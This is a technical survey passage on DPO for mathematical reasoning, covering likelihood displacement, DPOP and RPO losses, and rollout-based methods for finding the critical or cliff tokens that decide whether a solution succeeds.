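Mathematics is difficult for ordinary DPO because correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem often share most of their wording. *As Simple as Fine-tuning* (2024) notes that answers to mathematical problems vary much less than answers to other questions. Preference datasets for mathematics therefore contain many nearly identical pairs, some of which differ at only one token.

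In such a pair, almost all of the margin has to come from one difference. With $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 1 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 10. Solutions that diverge over 100 tokens can reach this with a difference of 0.1 per token. If "102" and "112" are the only difference, and the later tokens contribute little, training has to multiply the odds of the right number over the wrong one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. After those odds have risen a hundredfold, the factor on each token has only fallen from 0.05 to 0.039. DPO therefore keeps pushing down the wrong solution's probability long after the model has learned which number is right.

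Using an answer check to pick the preferred solution adds to the problem, because the DPO loss then has no finite optimum. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that DPO therefore drives the probability of the wrong solution towards zero whatever the value of $\beta$. This can make the model worse overall, because the right solution shares many of the same tokens.

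### Tokens after the first difference

*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) analysed pairs of solutions that differ at a single token. Training pushes the model in the right direction at that token but causes problems at the later tokens, which are the same in both solutions.

In the arithmetic example, "+" follows both "17 × 6 = 102, 102" and "17 × 6 = 112, 112". Suppose the model gives "+" a probability of 0.95 after the correct text and 0.80 after the incorrect text, perhaps because developers had already fine-tuned it on correct solutions. Training changes a token's own score by the factor, here 0.05, times $1-p$. The chosen solution therefore raises the score of "+" by 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the rejected solution lowers it by 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. If the network processes the two contexts identically, the net change is −0.0075 and "+" becomes less probable even in the correct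 solution, whereas it becomes more probable there if the network processes them as unrelated. With these numbers, "+" becomes less probable in the correct solution when more than a quarter of the decrease carries over from the incorrect one.

Pal and colleagues also saw the chosen responses become less probable during actual training, as several other groups did in 2024. Their remedy, called DPO-Positive or DPOP, subtracts a penalty inside the margin. In the notation used so far, the formula that *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives for it is

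$$m_{\text{DPOP}}=\beta\big[\rho_w-\rho_l-\lambda\max(0,-\rho_w)\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero as long as the chosen solution is at least as probable as it was under the reference model. Suppose that training has lowered the log-ratio of the chosen solution to −2 and that of the rejected one to −12. The ordinary margin is 1, which looks like progress. With $\lambda=5$ the DPOP margin is 0, the same as before training began.

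While the penalty applies, each token of the chosen solution gets $1+\lambda$ times the factor of a rejected token, so the updates to the shared opening no longer cancel and the opening becomes more probable. But the penalty does not depend on the rejected solution's probability, and it does not reduce the push against that solution. In this example, lowering the margin from 1 to 0 raises that push from 0.027 to 0.05 per token.

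### When the chosen response loses probability

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect likelihood displacement and showed that it can occur even when a model is trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, averaged over ten runs. Most of the tokens that became notably more probable were harmless variants such as "yes". But when they trained a smaller model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became much more probable.

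The harm therefore depends on where the lost probability goes. A correct solution can be worded in many ways, and a shift towards another correct wording does no harm. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) nevertheless describes displacement as a particular risk in mathematics, because only a few of the possible responses are correct. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a related pattern called squeezing, in which the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability to outputs that were already likely. On a problem the model usually gets wrong, those outputs would mostly be wrong solutions.

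To predict which pairs cause displacement, Razin and colleagues compared the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors in which the network represents the text so far before it scores the next token. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these vectors over the positions of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected response. Their similarity score, called CHES, is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2.$$

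The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each embedding freely, so the researchers tested the prediction empirically. They ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, by score, took groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. In every model they tried, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the fall in probability. In the groups with low scores, the chosen responses became more probable.

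Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement, although Pal and colleagues had suggested that it would. The CHES formula may explain why. Two identical responses have a score of exactly zero and cause no displacement because their gradients cancel. Scores well above zero tend to come from pairs with a longer rejected response. In the extreme case where every position has the same unit-length embedding, a chosen response of 100 tokens scores 5,000 against a rejected response of 150 tokens and −4,000 against one of 60. Razin and colleagues found that the rejected response was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs. The length of a wrong mathematical solution may also matter as much as how many of its tokens differ, but they did not test mathematical pairs separately.

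### Adding a log-likelihood term

A cheaper repair than searching for troublesome pairs is to reward the model directly for keeping the chosen solution probable. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{T_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),$$

where $T_w$ is the number of tokens in the chosen solution. The added term is the loss for ordinary imitation of that solution. It gives each chosen token an upward factor of $\alpha/T_w$, including those in the shared opening, where DPO's own contributions cancel. With $\alpha=1$, the value they used, and a solution of 200 tokens, this factor is 0.005, a tenth of DPO's initial 0.05. DPO's factor shrinks as the margin grows but the new one does not, and the two are equal at a margin of about 2.9.

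The researchers started from Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta. For each GSM8K training problem, they sampled 30 solutions and formed up to ten pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs in total. They repeated the process with each newly trained model, and followed a similar procedure for MATH.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% |
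| Imitation of chosen solutions | 65.2% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 60.3% | 10.5% |
| DPO with the added term, one round | 73.1% | 17.7% |
| DPO with the added term, last round | 81.6% | 20.8% |

Removing the term from the first round lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH. On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less probable under plain DPO and more probable with the term, as the displacement account predicts. On MATH, their probability rose slightly even under plain DPO, yet accuracy did not improve. Displacement therefore does not fully explain DPO's poor result on the harder problems.

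After one round, the combined loss, which also uses rejected solutions, beat imitation by 7.9 points on GSM8K but by only 0.9 on MATH. The MATH test set has 5,000 problems, so each score has a standard error of about half a point and the smaller difference could be chance. The case for using rejected solutions is stronger on GSM8K, where imitation alone raised the probability of wrong solutions almost as much as that of right ones. Sampling new solutions for a second round also helped, giving 78.0%, compared with 74.8% from doubling the number of pairs in the first round.

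Later comparisons refer to DPO with this term as RPO, and Lin and colleagues use RPO as a baseline for cDPO, their critical-token method. The term also helps newer models, though the measured gain is smaller. In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on solutions it generated during training. Averaged over six mathematics test sets, accuracy was 43.1% with imitation, 43.5% with DPO and 45.7% with DPO plus the term. They selected the best checkpoint using mathematics tests, which probably inflates all three scores.

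Leng and colleagues also tried four losses that compare whole groups of right and wrong solutions instead of single pairs. With the added term, the four losses reached averages of 46.6% to 47.6%. Removing it lowered the average for every loss, and several runs collapsed after early gains. Comparing more solutions per problem is thus another way to improve on plain DPO without labelling any tokens. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tries a more basic repair by replacing the KL divergence from which DPO derives with other measures of drift.

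These results make plain DPO a weak baseline. A token-level method could beat it only because it keeps the chosen solution probable, which the log-likelihood term does without rollouts or searching for the mistake. Showing that a token-level method assigns credit better therefore requires a comparison with RPO. The experiments of Pang and Leng did not include token labels, so they don't show whether such labels would help more.

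### Whole-response training in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of whole-response DPO on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The family includes Think models, which write long reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which respond directly. The scores below were measured before and after the DPO stage, and all of them before reinforcement learning.

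| Model | MATH before | MATH after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 94.4% | 92.4% | 57.6% | 62.7% |
| Think 32B | 95.6% | 95.9% | 66.2% | 70.7% |
| Instruct 7B | 65.1% | 79.6% | 7.2% | 20.4% |
| Instruct 32B | 74.4% | 86.6% | 8.2% | 23.3% |

Seven of the eight scores rose. Think 7B's score on MATH fell by 2 points, which was probably a real loss because repeated evaluations on MATH typically varied by about 0.25 points. The Think models had little room to improve on MATH, so their gains on AIME are better evidence of what DPO added.

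The paired responses were quite different from each other, not near-copies of one solution. For the Think models, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The team relied on this gap in ability and did not select pairs by whether the final answers were right. Only about a tenth of the 200,000 prompts were about mathematics.

The improvement depended on the rejected responses. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned a development version of the 7B Think model on the chosen responses alone, its AIME 2025 score fell from 58.8% to 52.8%, whereas DPO on the chosen and rejected pairs raised it to 66.3%. In a single run, the benefit also persisted after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, when the model scored 64.2% with prior DPO and 62.4% without it.

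Some of the improvement may come from longer answers. The stronger model's responses tended to be longer, and Olmo 3 reports that scores on MATH and AIME rise with response length. For the Instruct models, the team limited the length difference only in the chat and multi-turn data, so the mathematics pairs could still teach the model to write more. Olmo 3 shows that whole-response DPO can raise mathematics scores when the two responses differ clearly in quality, but it does not test pairs that differ by a few tokens.

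### Choosing pairs

The same team measured how much the source of the pairs matters. A development version of the 7B Instruct model scored 65.5% on MATH before DPO. Training on pairs drawn from a pool of mostly strong models and ranked by a GPT judge raised the score to 72.2%, while training on pairs of responses from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B raised it to 79.1%. The contrast between chosen and rejected responses may not be the only reason for the difference, because the chosen responses also came from different models. When the team kept the GPT judge but added weak models to the pool and always rejected the worst response, the average over all tasks rose by 2 points but the MATH score rose by only 0.4.

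Correct labels also matter less than one might expect. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nvidia's Nemotron-8B on four kinds of pairs built from the same 3,500 problems. The untrained model averaged about 71.1% on mathematics tests. Training it to prefer right solutions to wrong ones raised the average to 73.0%, and training it to prefer one wrong solution to another raised it to 71.9%. Even training it to prefer wrong solutions to right ones gave a score between these two. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. That fits the result for pairs of wrong solutions, but the gain from reversed labels is harder to explain this way and could come from changes in style or length. A gain of a point or two over the starting model is therefore weak evidence that a method has identified the tokens that caused the errors.

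Selecting pairs by quality made training more efficient. Another model rated each solution on criteria such as whether every step followed from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in rating matched or beat training on all 16,500.

The clearest evidence for filtering out pairs of similar responses comes from outside mathematics. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses, as measured by length-adjusted CHES scores, raised the refusal rate instead, but the rate dropped again when they kept more than about 15% of the pairs. Adding a log-likelihood term to the loss also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less than filtering did.

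For mathematics, *As Simple as Fine-tuning* reports that removing pairs with a small edit distance can prevent collapse, but models trained this way often do poorly on question-answering tests. Such a filter would also discard some of the most informative pairs. If two solutions differ only in that one has "102" where the other has "112", the pair is risky for whole-response DPO, but it shows exactly where the mistake is.

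## Measurements of how much a single token decides

Most wrong solutions have no nearly identical correct solution to compare them with, so researchers have to find the deciding token by experiment. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) states the hypothesis behind these experiments, which is that replacing one token with a probable alternative can change the outcome, even though most of the tokens a model is likely to write affect only the wording.

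### The rollout experiment

Researchers take one finished solution and run rollouts after every token to estimate the probability of success from that point. Plotted against token position, this probability is flat where tokens change it little and steep where a single token changes it a lot.

The curve obeys a simple rule, provided the rollouts use the same sampling settings as the original solution. The success probability before a token is the average of the success probabilities after each possible token, weighted by how likely the model is to write it. Suppose the model writes a certain token with probability $p$. Let $V$ be the success probability before the token, $V_{\text{tok}}$ the probability after it, and $V_{\text{other}}$ the average after the alternatives. Then

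$$V-V_{\text{tok}}=(1-p)\,(V_{\text{other}}-V_{\text{tok}})\le 1-p.$$

A token can lower the success probability by no more than the chance that the model would have written something else. In the problem 17 × 6 + 5, the success probability falls from 0.80 to 0.05 when the model writes "112" after "17 × 6 =". A fall that large is possible only if the model writes "112" there at most 21% of the time. If it always wrote "112", the success probability would already be 0.05 before that token and would not fall.

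*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured these curves on AIME 2024 problems that each model solved only some of the time, using 128 rollouts per point. Among solutions that ended correctly, only 15% to 45% of the curves, depending on the model, rose without a marked fall.

Some of the steep parts of the curve are where a mathematician would expect them, such as a rise when the model identifies a symmetry in the problem, but others are not. In one solution, the success rate fell sharply when the model tried a standard inequality, which was valid but didn't help. It later rose sharply at a simple arithmetic step that this model tends to get wrong. In another solution, the curve stayed flat until the end, where the model guessed the right answer. Rollouts measure how a token changes one model's chance of success, so a token can have a large effect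 without being a mistake or an insight.

### Critical tokens

Lin and colleagues applied the experiment to wrong solutions only. They took 100 solutions to GSM8K training problems and 100 to MATH training problems, all written by Llama-3-8B, and ran 64 rollouts at every token. A critical token, in their definition, is the first token that meets two conditions:

- none of the rollouts from it succeeds;
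- after every later token, fewer than 5% of rollouts succeed, which with 64 rollouts means three at most.

In one problem, Mathilda pays a first instalment of $125 on a debt and still has 75% left to pay. The task is to find the original debt. The model's solution starts by stating that she "owed" $125 and ends at $93.75. No rollout that kept "owed" reached the right answer, $500, but replacing it with "paid" often led to that answer.

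Lin and colleagues found a critical token in all 100 MATH solutions and in 99 of the 100 from GSM8K. Nearly any wrong solution will meet both conditions by its last few tokens, because almost every rollout fails once the solution has stated a wrong final answer. The position of the critical token and the effect of making the model avoid it are therefore more informative than these counts.

To test the effect of avoiding the critical token, the researchers cut each solution just before it, barred the model from writing that token next, and let the model continue. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 was about 30% on both datasets, and pass@64 was 91% on one and 95% on the other. Scores with the critical token left in place are zero by definition, so comparing against them gives no further information.

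The 30% recovery rate is an average over some solutions that recover easily once the model avoids the token and others that rarely do. If every solution had a 30% chance of recovering, at least one of two attempts would succeed 51% of the time, and at least one of eight would succeed 94% of the time. The measured figures were about 41% and 65%.

The experiment also does not compare replacing the critical token with sampling a whole new solution. *Finding the Cracks* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on 100 wrong GSM8K solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and replacing the token corrected more of them. Its definition of a critical token is slightly looser, allowing up to about 5% success at the token itself and 10% afterwards.

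### The deciding token and the visible mistake

Lin and colleagues compared each critical token with the token that a human annotator had marked as the error. The two differed in 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions, so having a person or a calculator find the mistakes would not reliably identify the critical tokens.

| Position of the critical token | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
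| Before the marked error | 33 | 56 |
| At the marked error | 35 | 13 |
| After the marked error | 32 | 31 |

The mismatch was 57% on GSM8K and 80% on MATH even for calculation errors, where one might expect a single wrong number to be responsible.

A critical token can come before the error because it commits the model to the wrong approach, as "owed" did. More generally, the rule for success curves implies that if the model nearly always makes a certain mistake once it reaches a certain point, the success probability can't fall much at the mistake. It must have fallen earlier, when the model took the route to that point.

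A critical token can come after the error because the model may still correct itself for a while. In the arithmetic example, 5% of rollouts succeed after the wrong product, "112". If none succeeds after "117", then "117" is the critical token, even though it is the correct sum of 112 and 5. A label based on this definition would therefore mark the correct addition instead of the wrong product.

Part of the mismatch is probably sampling noise. When the true success probability is 2%, about a quarter of batches of 64 rollouts contain no success, so the first zero can easily appear a few tokens early or late.

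Critical tokens also include both words and symbols, so a program that checked only the arithmetic would miss many of them. Of the 100 on GSM8K, 40 were ordinary words, 32 were numbers and 15 were punctuation marks. On MATH, the largest group was operators, with 31, more than numbers, with 25.

### Cliff tokens

Ko and colleagues object that a critical token marks the point where the chance of success has already gone, not the point where the model lost it. They look for the fall itself. Let $\hat p_{t-1}$ and $\hat p_t$ be the estimated success probabilities before and after token $t$, each from 64 rollouts. The token is a cliff token if

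$$\hat p_{t-1}-\hat p_t>0.1+1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})}{64}+\frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{64}}.$$

The square root is the standard error of the difference between the two estimates, and 1.645 is the usual multiplier for a one-sided test at 95% confidence. The base of 0.1 comes from Bachmann and colleagues, who count a curve as steadily rising if it never falls by more than this amount in one step. The resulting threshold is a fall of 0.18 to 0.24, depending on where the fall starts. Microsoft's Phi-4 report instead defines "pivotal tokens" by a fixed change of 0.2, up or down.

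In the arithmetic example, "112" is a cliff token because the fall there is 0.75, which exceeds the threshold of 0.19. "117" cannot be one because the fall there can be at most 0.05. The two definitions therefore pick different tokens from the same solution, and here the cliff token is the one a teacher would mark as the mistake.

A cliff token may or may not be the model's actual mistake. In one solution by Llama-3.1-8B, the cliff token is a plain error, a "7" in a wrong factorization of 1,092. In another, by Qwen3-4B, neither of the two cliff tokens is the number the model miscalculated.

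Ko and colleagues tested seven open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote one solution to each of 230 problems: 100 from GSM1K, 100 from MATH500 and all 30 from AIME 2025. Of the 1,610 solutions, 358 contained cliff tokens, for a total of 709.

Most of these cliffs are moderate, and a typical cliff token makes failure more likely but not certain. When the researchers raised the base from 0.1 to 0.2, which requires a fall of roughly 0.3, only 202 cliff tokens remained. With a base of 0.4, which requires a fall of about a half, 80 remained.

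### Resampling before and after the first cliff

To find out whether cliff tokens contribute to failure, Ko and colleagues took each wrong solution that had at least one and sampled 64 new completions from just before the first cliff token and 64 from just after it. Reusing the old rollouts would have exaggerated the effect, because a search for large falls tends to pick out positions where the estimate before the token happened to be too high and the estimate after it too low. Unlike Lin and colleagues, they did not bar the cliff token, so the model could write it again.

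The table gives pass@1 in each case.

| Model | GSM1K, before | GSM1K, after | MATH500, before | MATH500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

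The effect is clearest for the Llama models. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, pass@1 was 0.60 before the cliff and 0.23 after it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.23 to 0.50. The evidence for the other models is weaker. Each of the two larger Qwen models had only four wrong GSM1K solutions with a cliff. Several of the differences are also below 0.18, the smallest fall the threshold accepts, so some of the falls the search flagged must have been partly noise.

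Ko and colleagues also report that, for every cliff, at least one of the 64 attempts from before it succeeded. The definition of a cliff makes this almost certain, because it requires an estimated success probability of at least 0.18 beforehand, and at that rate 64 failures in a row are extremely unlikely.

Restarting before the first cliff token recovered more wrong solutions than restarting before the critical token in 18 of 19 comparable settings. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, 43% of attempts restarted before the cliff token succeeded, compared with 12% of those restarted before the critical token. These figures are averages over all wrong solutions, with those that had no cliff token counted as failures. The difference is expected from the definitions, since a critical token usually appears when little chance of success is left. The earlier position is more useful for teaching the model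 a better choice because a better choice there can still change the result.

### Falls that the model later reverses

Of the 358 solutions with a cliff, 116 (32.4%) still ended with the right answer. Nearly half of the 358 had more than one cliff. In the Qwen3-4B solution to an AIME problem mentioned above, success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at the first cliff token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at the second. Then the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic, and success rose to 0.80.

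Larger models finished correctly more often after a cliff. The share of correct finishes rose from 28% to 52% between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, and from 23% to 35% between the smallest and largest Llama models. Ko and colleagues suggest that stronger self-correction could explain this. But a model can also finish correctly without correcting anything. If a token lowers the success probability from 0.7 to 0.4, four in ten continuations will still succeed, perhaps because the token only led to a harder route.

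*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) can separate some of these cases by tracking which final answer is most likely at each point in a solution. It uses the term "detour success" for solutions in which the right answer stops being the most likely for a time and then becomes the most likely again.

These solutions cause a problem for whole-response labels. Their final answers are right, so an answer check can select them as chosen responses, and DPO then raises the probability of all their tokens, including the cliff tokens. The cliff tokens in correct solutions were often harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, pass@1 was 0.71 before them and 0.51 after. A method that puts token labels only on wrong solutions would not address this problem.

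Token labels can also be wrong here. The tokens after a sharp drop in the probability of a correct answer may include a correction worth learning, so a single drop does not show that the rest of the solution is bad. Labeling every token after the first drop as bad would also penalize phrases such as "But wait" that begin a correction.

### Deterministic, uncertain and sampled-off cliffs

Ko and colleagues sort cliff tokens by whether the token was the greedy one, meaning the model's most probable choice, and by how uncertain the model was. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is low when one candidate has nearly all the probability. Their cut-off of 0.0561 is the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1%.

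- **Deterministic cliffs** are greedy tokens with entropy below the cut-off. The model was more than 99% sure of them.
- **Uncertain cliffs** are greedy tokens with entropy above the cut-off. The model preferred them but had real alternatives.
- **Sampled-off cliffs** are tokens other than the greedy one, drawn by chance when entropy was above the cut-off.

| Model | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off |
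|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8% | 41.9% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 34.4% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0% | 28.8% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8% | 25.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 52.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2% | 29.8% | 21.4% |

Sampled-off tokens make up less than 5% of the tokens these models wrote, but 18% to 62% of the cliffs. Sampling an unlucky token is therefore a common way for a solution to go wrong. Replacing Qwen3-8B's 17 sampled-off cliffs with the greedy token raised success in 15 cases.

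In both families, larger models had a smaller share of sampled-off cliffs and a larger share of deterministic ones. Ko and colleagues conclude that with scale, a larger share of errors is systematic rather than due to chance. Model family made a bigger difference than size. More than half of the cliffs in Llama-3.1-8B were sampled-off, compared with 18% in Qwen3-8B, though the two families were run with different sampling settings, which may explain part of this gap.

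The deterministic type is hard to reconcile with the rule for success curves. A token that the model writes with more than 99% probability cannot lower the true success probability by 0.01 or more, yet it counts as a cliff only if the measured fall is at least 0.18. Unless the rollouts ran under different conditions from the original solution, deterministic cliffs must be false detections. Their growing share in larger models may then reflect noise more than habits. This would fit the small differences between resampling before and after the cliff for the two larger Qwen models.

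Ko and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B preferred the same token as Qwen3-8B at 44 of the larger model's 46 deterministic cliffs, and interpreted this as a bias shared by the Qwen3 family. But two related models will usually agree on a token when one of them gives it 99% probability, whether or not the solution goes wrong there. Supporting the claim would require comparing the cliffs with ordinary tokens of the same probability.

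The other two types don't have this problem, because the model had alternatives at those positions. These types are also the natural targets for training, because training can only shift probability towards a better token if the model already gives that token some chance.

### Problems without a cliff

A cliff token requires a drop of 0.18 in success probability, so a solution whose probability never reaches 0.18 cannot contain one, whatever errors it contains. More than half of Llama-3.2-1B's wrong solutions never reached that level. On AIME 2025, the model failed all 30 problems, and its success probability stayed below 0.05 throughout.

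The other models produced only slightly more AIME data on cliffs. Of the 210 AIME solutions from all seven models, 17 contained a cliff, and 11 of those were wrong. No model contributed more than four of the wrong ones, and two contributed none. The AIME rollouts were also limited to 4,096 tokens, half the limit for the original solutions, which may have caused some long but correct completions to be counted as failures. The evidence on cliff tokens therefore comes almost entirely from GSM1K and MATH500.

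Critical tokens have the opposite weakness. If a problem is far too hard for the model, every rollout fails, even from the first token of the solution, so that token counts as critical even though it did not affect the outcome. Under either definition, rollouts locate deciding tokens best on problems of medium difficulty. Rollouts and whole-response training both help little on the hardest problems because the model produces almost no correct solutions to compare with the wrong ones.

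### Detecting tokens by rewording the question

Rollouts at every token are expensive, and the measurements by Ko and colleagues took about 4,000 GPU-hours. Shi and colleagues propose a cheaper search based on the observation that models sometimes solve a reworded version of a problem that they failed in its original form. It works as follows:

1. The model solves the original question, always taking the most probable token.
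2. The model rewrites the question in several ways without changing the numbers or the logic. For mathematics the researchers used four versions.
3. Software places the original solution after each reworded question and has the model predict every token of it. This takes one pass through the text per version and generates nothing new.
4. Wherever the model's top prediction differs from the token in the solution, that token becomes a candidate.

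The method then scores each candidate $a_i$ at position $i$ by how strongly the model prefers another token there:

$$\Delta(a_i)=\max_{n}\Big[\max_{v}P_i^{(n)}(v)-P_i^{(n)}(a_i)\Big],$$

where $P_i^{(n)}$ is the model's distribution over the next token when the solution follows version $n$ of the question. The candidate with the highest score is the one the method selects. If the model gives the original token a probability of 0.1 under one rewording and another token 0.8, the score is at least 0.7.

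Shi and colleagues checked the candidates by running rollouts from some of them, and from random tokens, in 100 wrong GSM8K solutions. More of the candidates than of the random tokens had a success probability near zero, and replacing the candidates improved accuracy more. They then used the method to answer test questions. They restarted each solution at the selected token with ten alternatives and chose the answer that stayed most consistent across the reworded questions. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

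| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary solution | 77.4% | 31.0% |
| Majority vote over 48 solutions | 80.6% | 37.8% |
| Restart at a random token | 82.1% | 42.1% |
| Restart at the selected token | 88.2% | 50.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, which differ only in the choice of token. That choice made a difference of about 6 points on GSM8K and 8 on MATH500. Restarting at a random token already produced a sizeable part of the total gain, so an improvement over one ordinary solution would not by itself show that a method had found the right token.

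The method has an advantage over rollouts as a source of training labels on hard problems because it doesn't need any successful completions. But it always selects some token if the rewording changes any prediction, and a harmless synonym could score highly. Shi and colleagues give an example in which it selects a token in a correct solution and the new completions all reach the same correct answer. The score alone could not have shown that this token made no difference.

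## Experiments with pairs that isolate an error

Once a search has located the step or token that decided whether a solution was correct, the simplest way to use it is to cut the training pair down to little else. The loss is still ordinary DPO, which gives every token in a pair a weight of the same size, but the pair now contains far fewer irrelevant tokens. Researchers have tried this with whole steps and with single tokens.

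### Cutting a wrong solution at its worst step

The most thorough test with steps comes from Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B, two open models with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the training problems, in the style of GSM8K and MATH, and supplied a solution to each. The researchers first fine-tuned each model to imitate these solutions and then applied a method they call per-step DPO:

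1. The fine-tuned model writes eight wrong solutions to each problem.
2. Rollouts from the end of every step estimate the chance that at least one of five completions is correct.
3. The algorithm finds the first step at which this best-of-5 estimate is lowest and deletes everything after it.
4. The shortened solution becomes the rejected response, and a complete correct solution to the same problem becomes the chosen one.
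5. Ordinary DPO trains on these pairs, with the fine-tuned model as the reference model.

If $p$ is the ordinary success probability after a step, the best-of-5 estimate approximates $1-(1-p)^5$. When $p$ falls from 0.8 to 0.5, this value drops only from 0.9997 to 0.97, but when $p$ falls to 0.05, it drops to 0.23. The measure hardly changes at steps that cause moderate setbacks and drops sharply at steps from which the model rarely recovers. Setlur and colleagues also chose it because the estimates are less noisy when most values are close to 1.

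A finished wrong solution has no chance of success left, so the lowest estimate is always zero. In effect, the algorithm cuts after the first step from which no sampled completion succeeds. *Self-Explore* (2024), which the method builds on, calls this step the "first pit". The first pit is closer to a critical token than to a cliff token because it marks where the chance of success ran out.

Under this rule, more precise estimates do not always give a better cut. In the problem 17 × 6 + 5, about 5% of completions still succeed after "17 × 6 = 112". Five completions would all fail 77% of the time, in which case the cut would come right after "112" and remove the correct addition, "112 + 5 = 117", from the rejected response. With hundreds of completions, a few would succeed, so the cut would move to the end of the addition and leave the pair unchanged.

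A fuller version of the method also truncates correct solutions. It looks for the first step after which success becomes unlikely, even though the solution itself succeeded, and uses the text up to that step as another rejected response.

### The link to advantage-weighted learning

Setlur and colleagues justify the method with a theorem, numbered 6.1 in their paper, about a cleaner kind of pair. Both responses share an opening written by the fine-tuned model and differ only in the next step. The rejected step, $y^-$, also comes from that model. The sampling favours a chosen step $y^+$ in proportion to $\sigma(A(y^+)-A(y^-))$, where $A$ is the advantage. For such pairs, DPO has the same optimum as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning, which maximizes

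$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i e^{A(y_i)/\beta}\,\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big]$$

over solutions from the fine-tuned model. This amounts to imitating the model's own solutions while giving more weight to steps that raised the success probability and less to steps that lowered it.

The reason is easiest to see if the advantage plays the part of the reward in the Bradley–Terry model. The DPO loss is then lowest when $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios equals the difference between the two advantages. The best policy is therefore

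$$\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\,e^{A(y_i)/\beta},$$

and the weighted objective reaches its maximum at the same distribution.

Suppose the model writes "102" four times as often as "112" after "17 × 6 =", and the advantages are 0.19 and −0.75. With $\beta=1$, the optimum multiplies the odds of "102" over "112" by $e^{0.94}$, raising them from 4:1 to about 10:1. Where every possible next step has the same advantage, the optimum leaves their probabilities unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO is consistent with some reward for each token. The result here is stronger because the pairs determine which reward it is.

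Most of the experiments used pairs that only approximately isolate an error. The chosen response was a complete solution with its own opening, so the loss still penalized the correct steps before the error in the rejected solution. *Self-Explore* comes closer to the theorem's setting because it moves those steps into the prompt and samples the chosen continuation from the same point.

The labels in the experiments also differ from those the theorem assumes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, "112" would win about 28% of its comparisons with "102", since "102" would win with probability $\sigma(0.94) \approx 0.72$. In the experiments the correct solution always won, so the loss had no finite optimum. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect good credit assignment from cut pairs, but it does not strictly apply to the runs that tested them.

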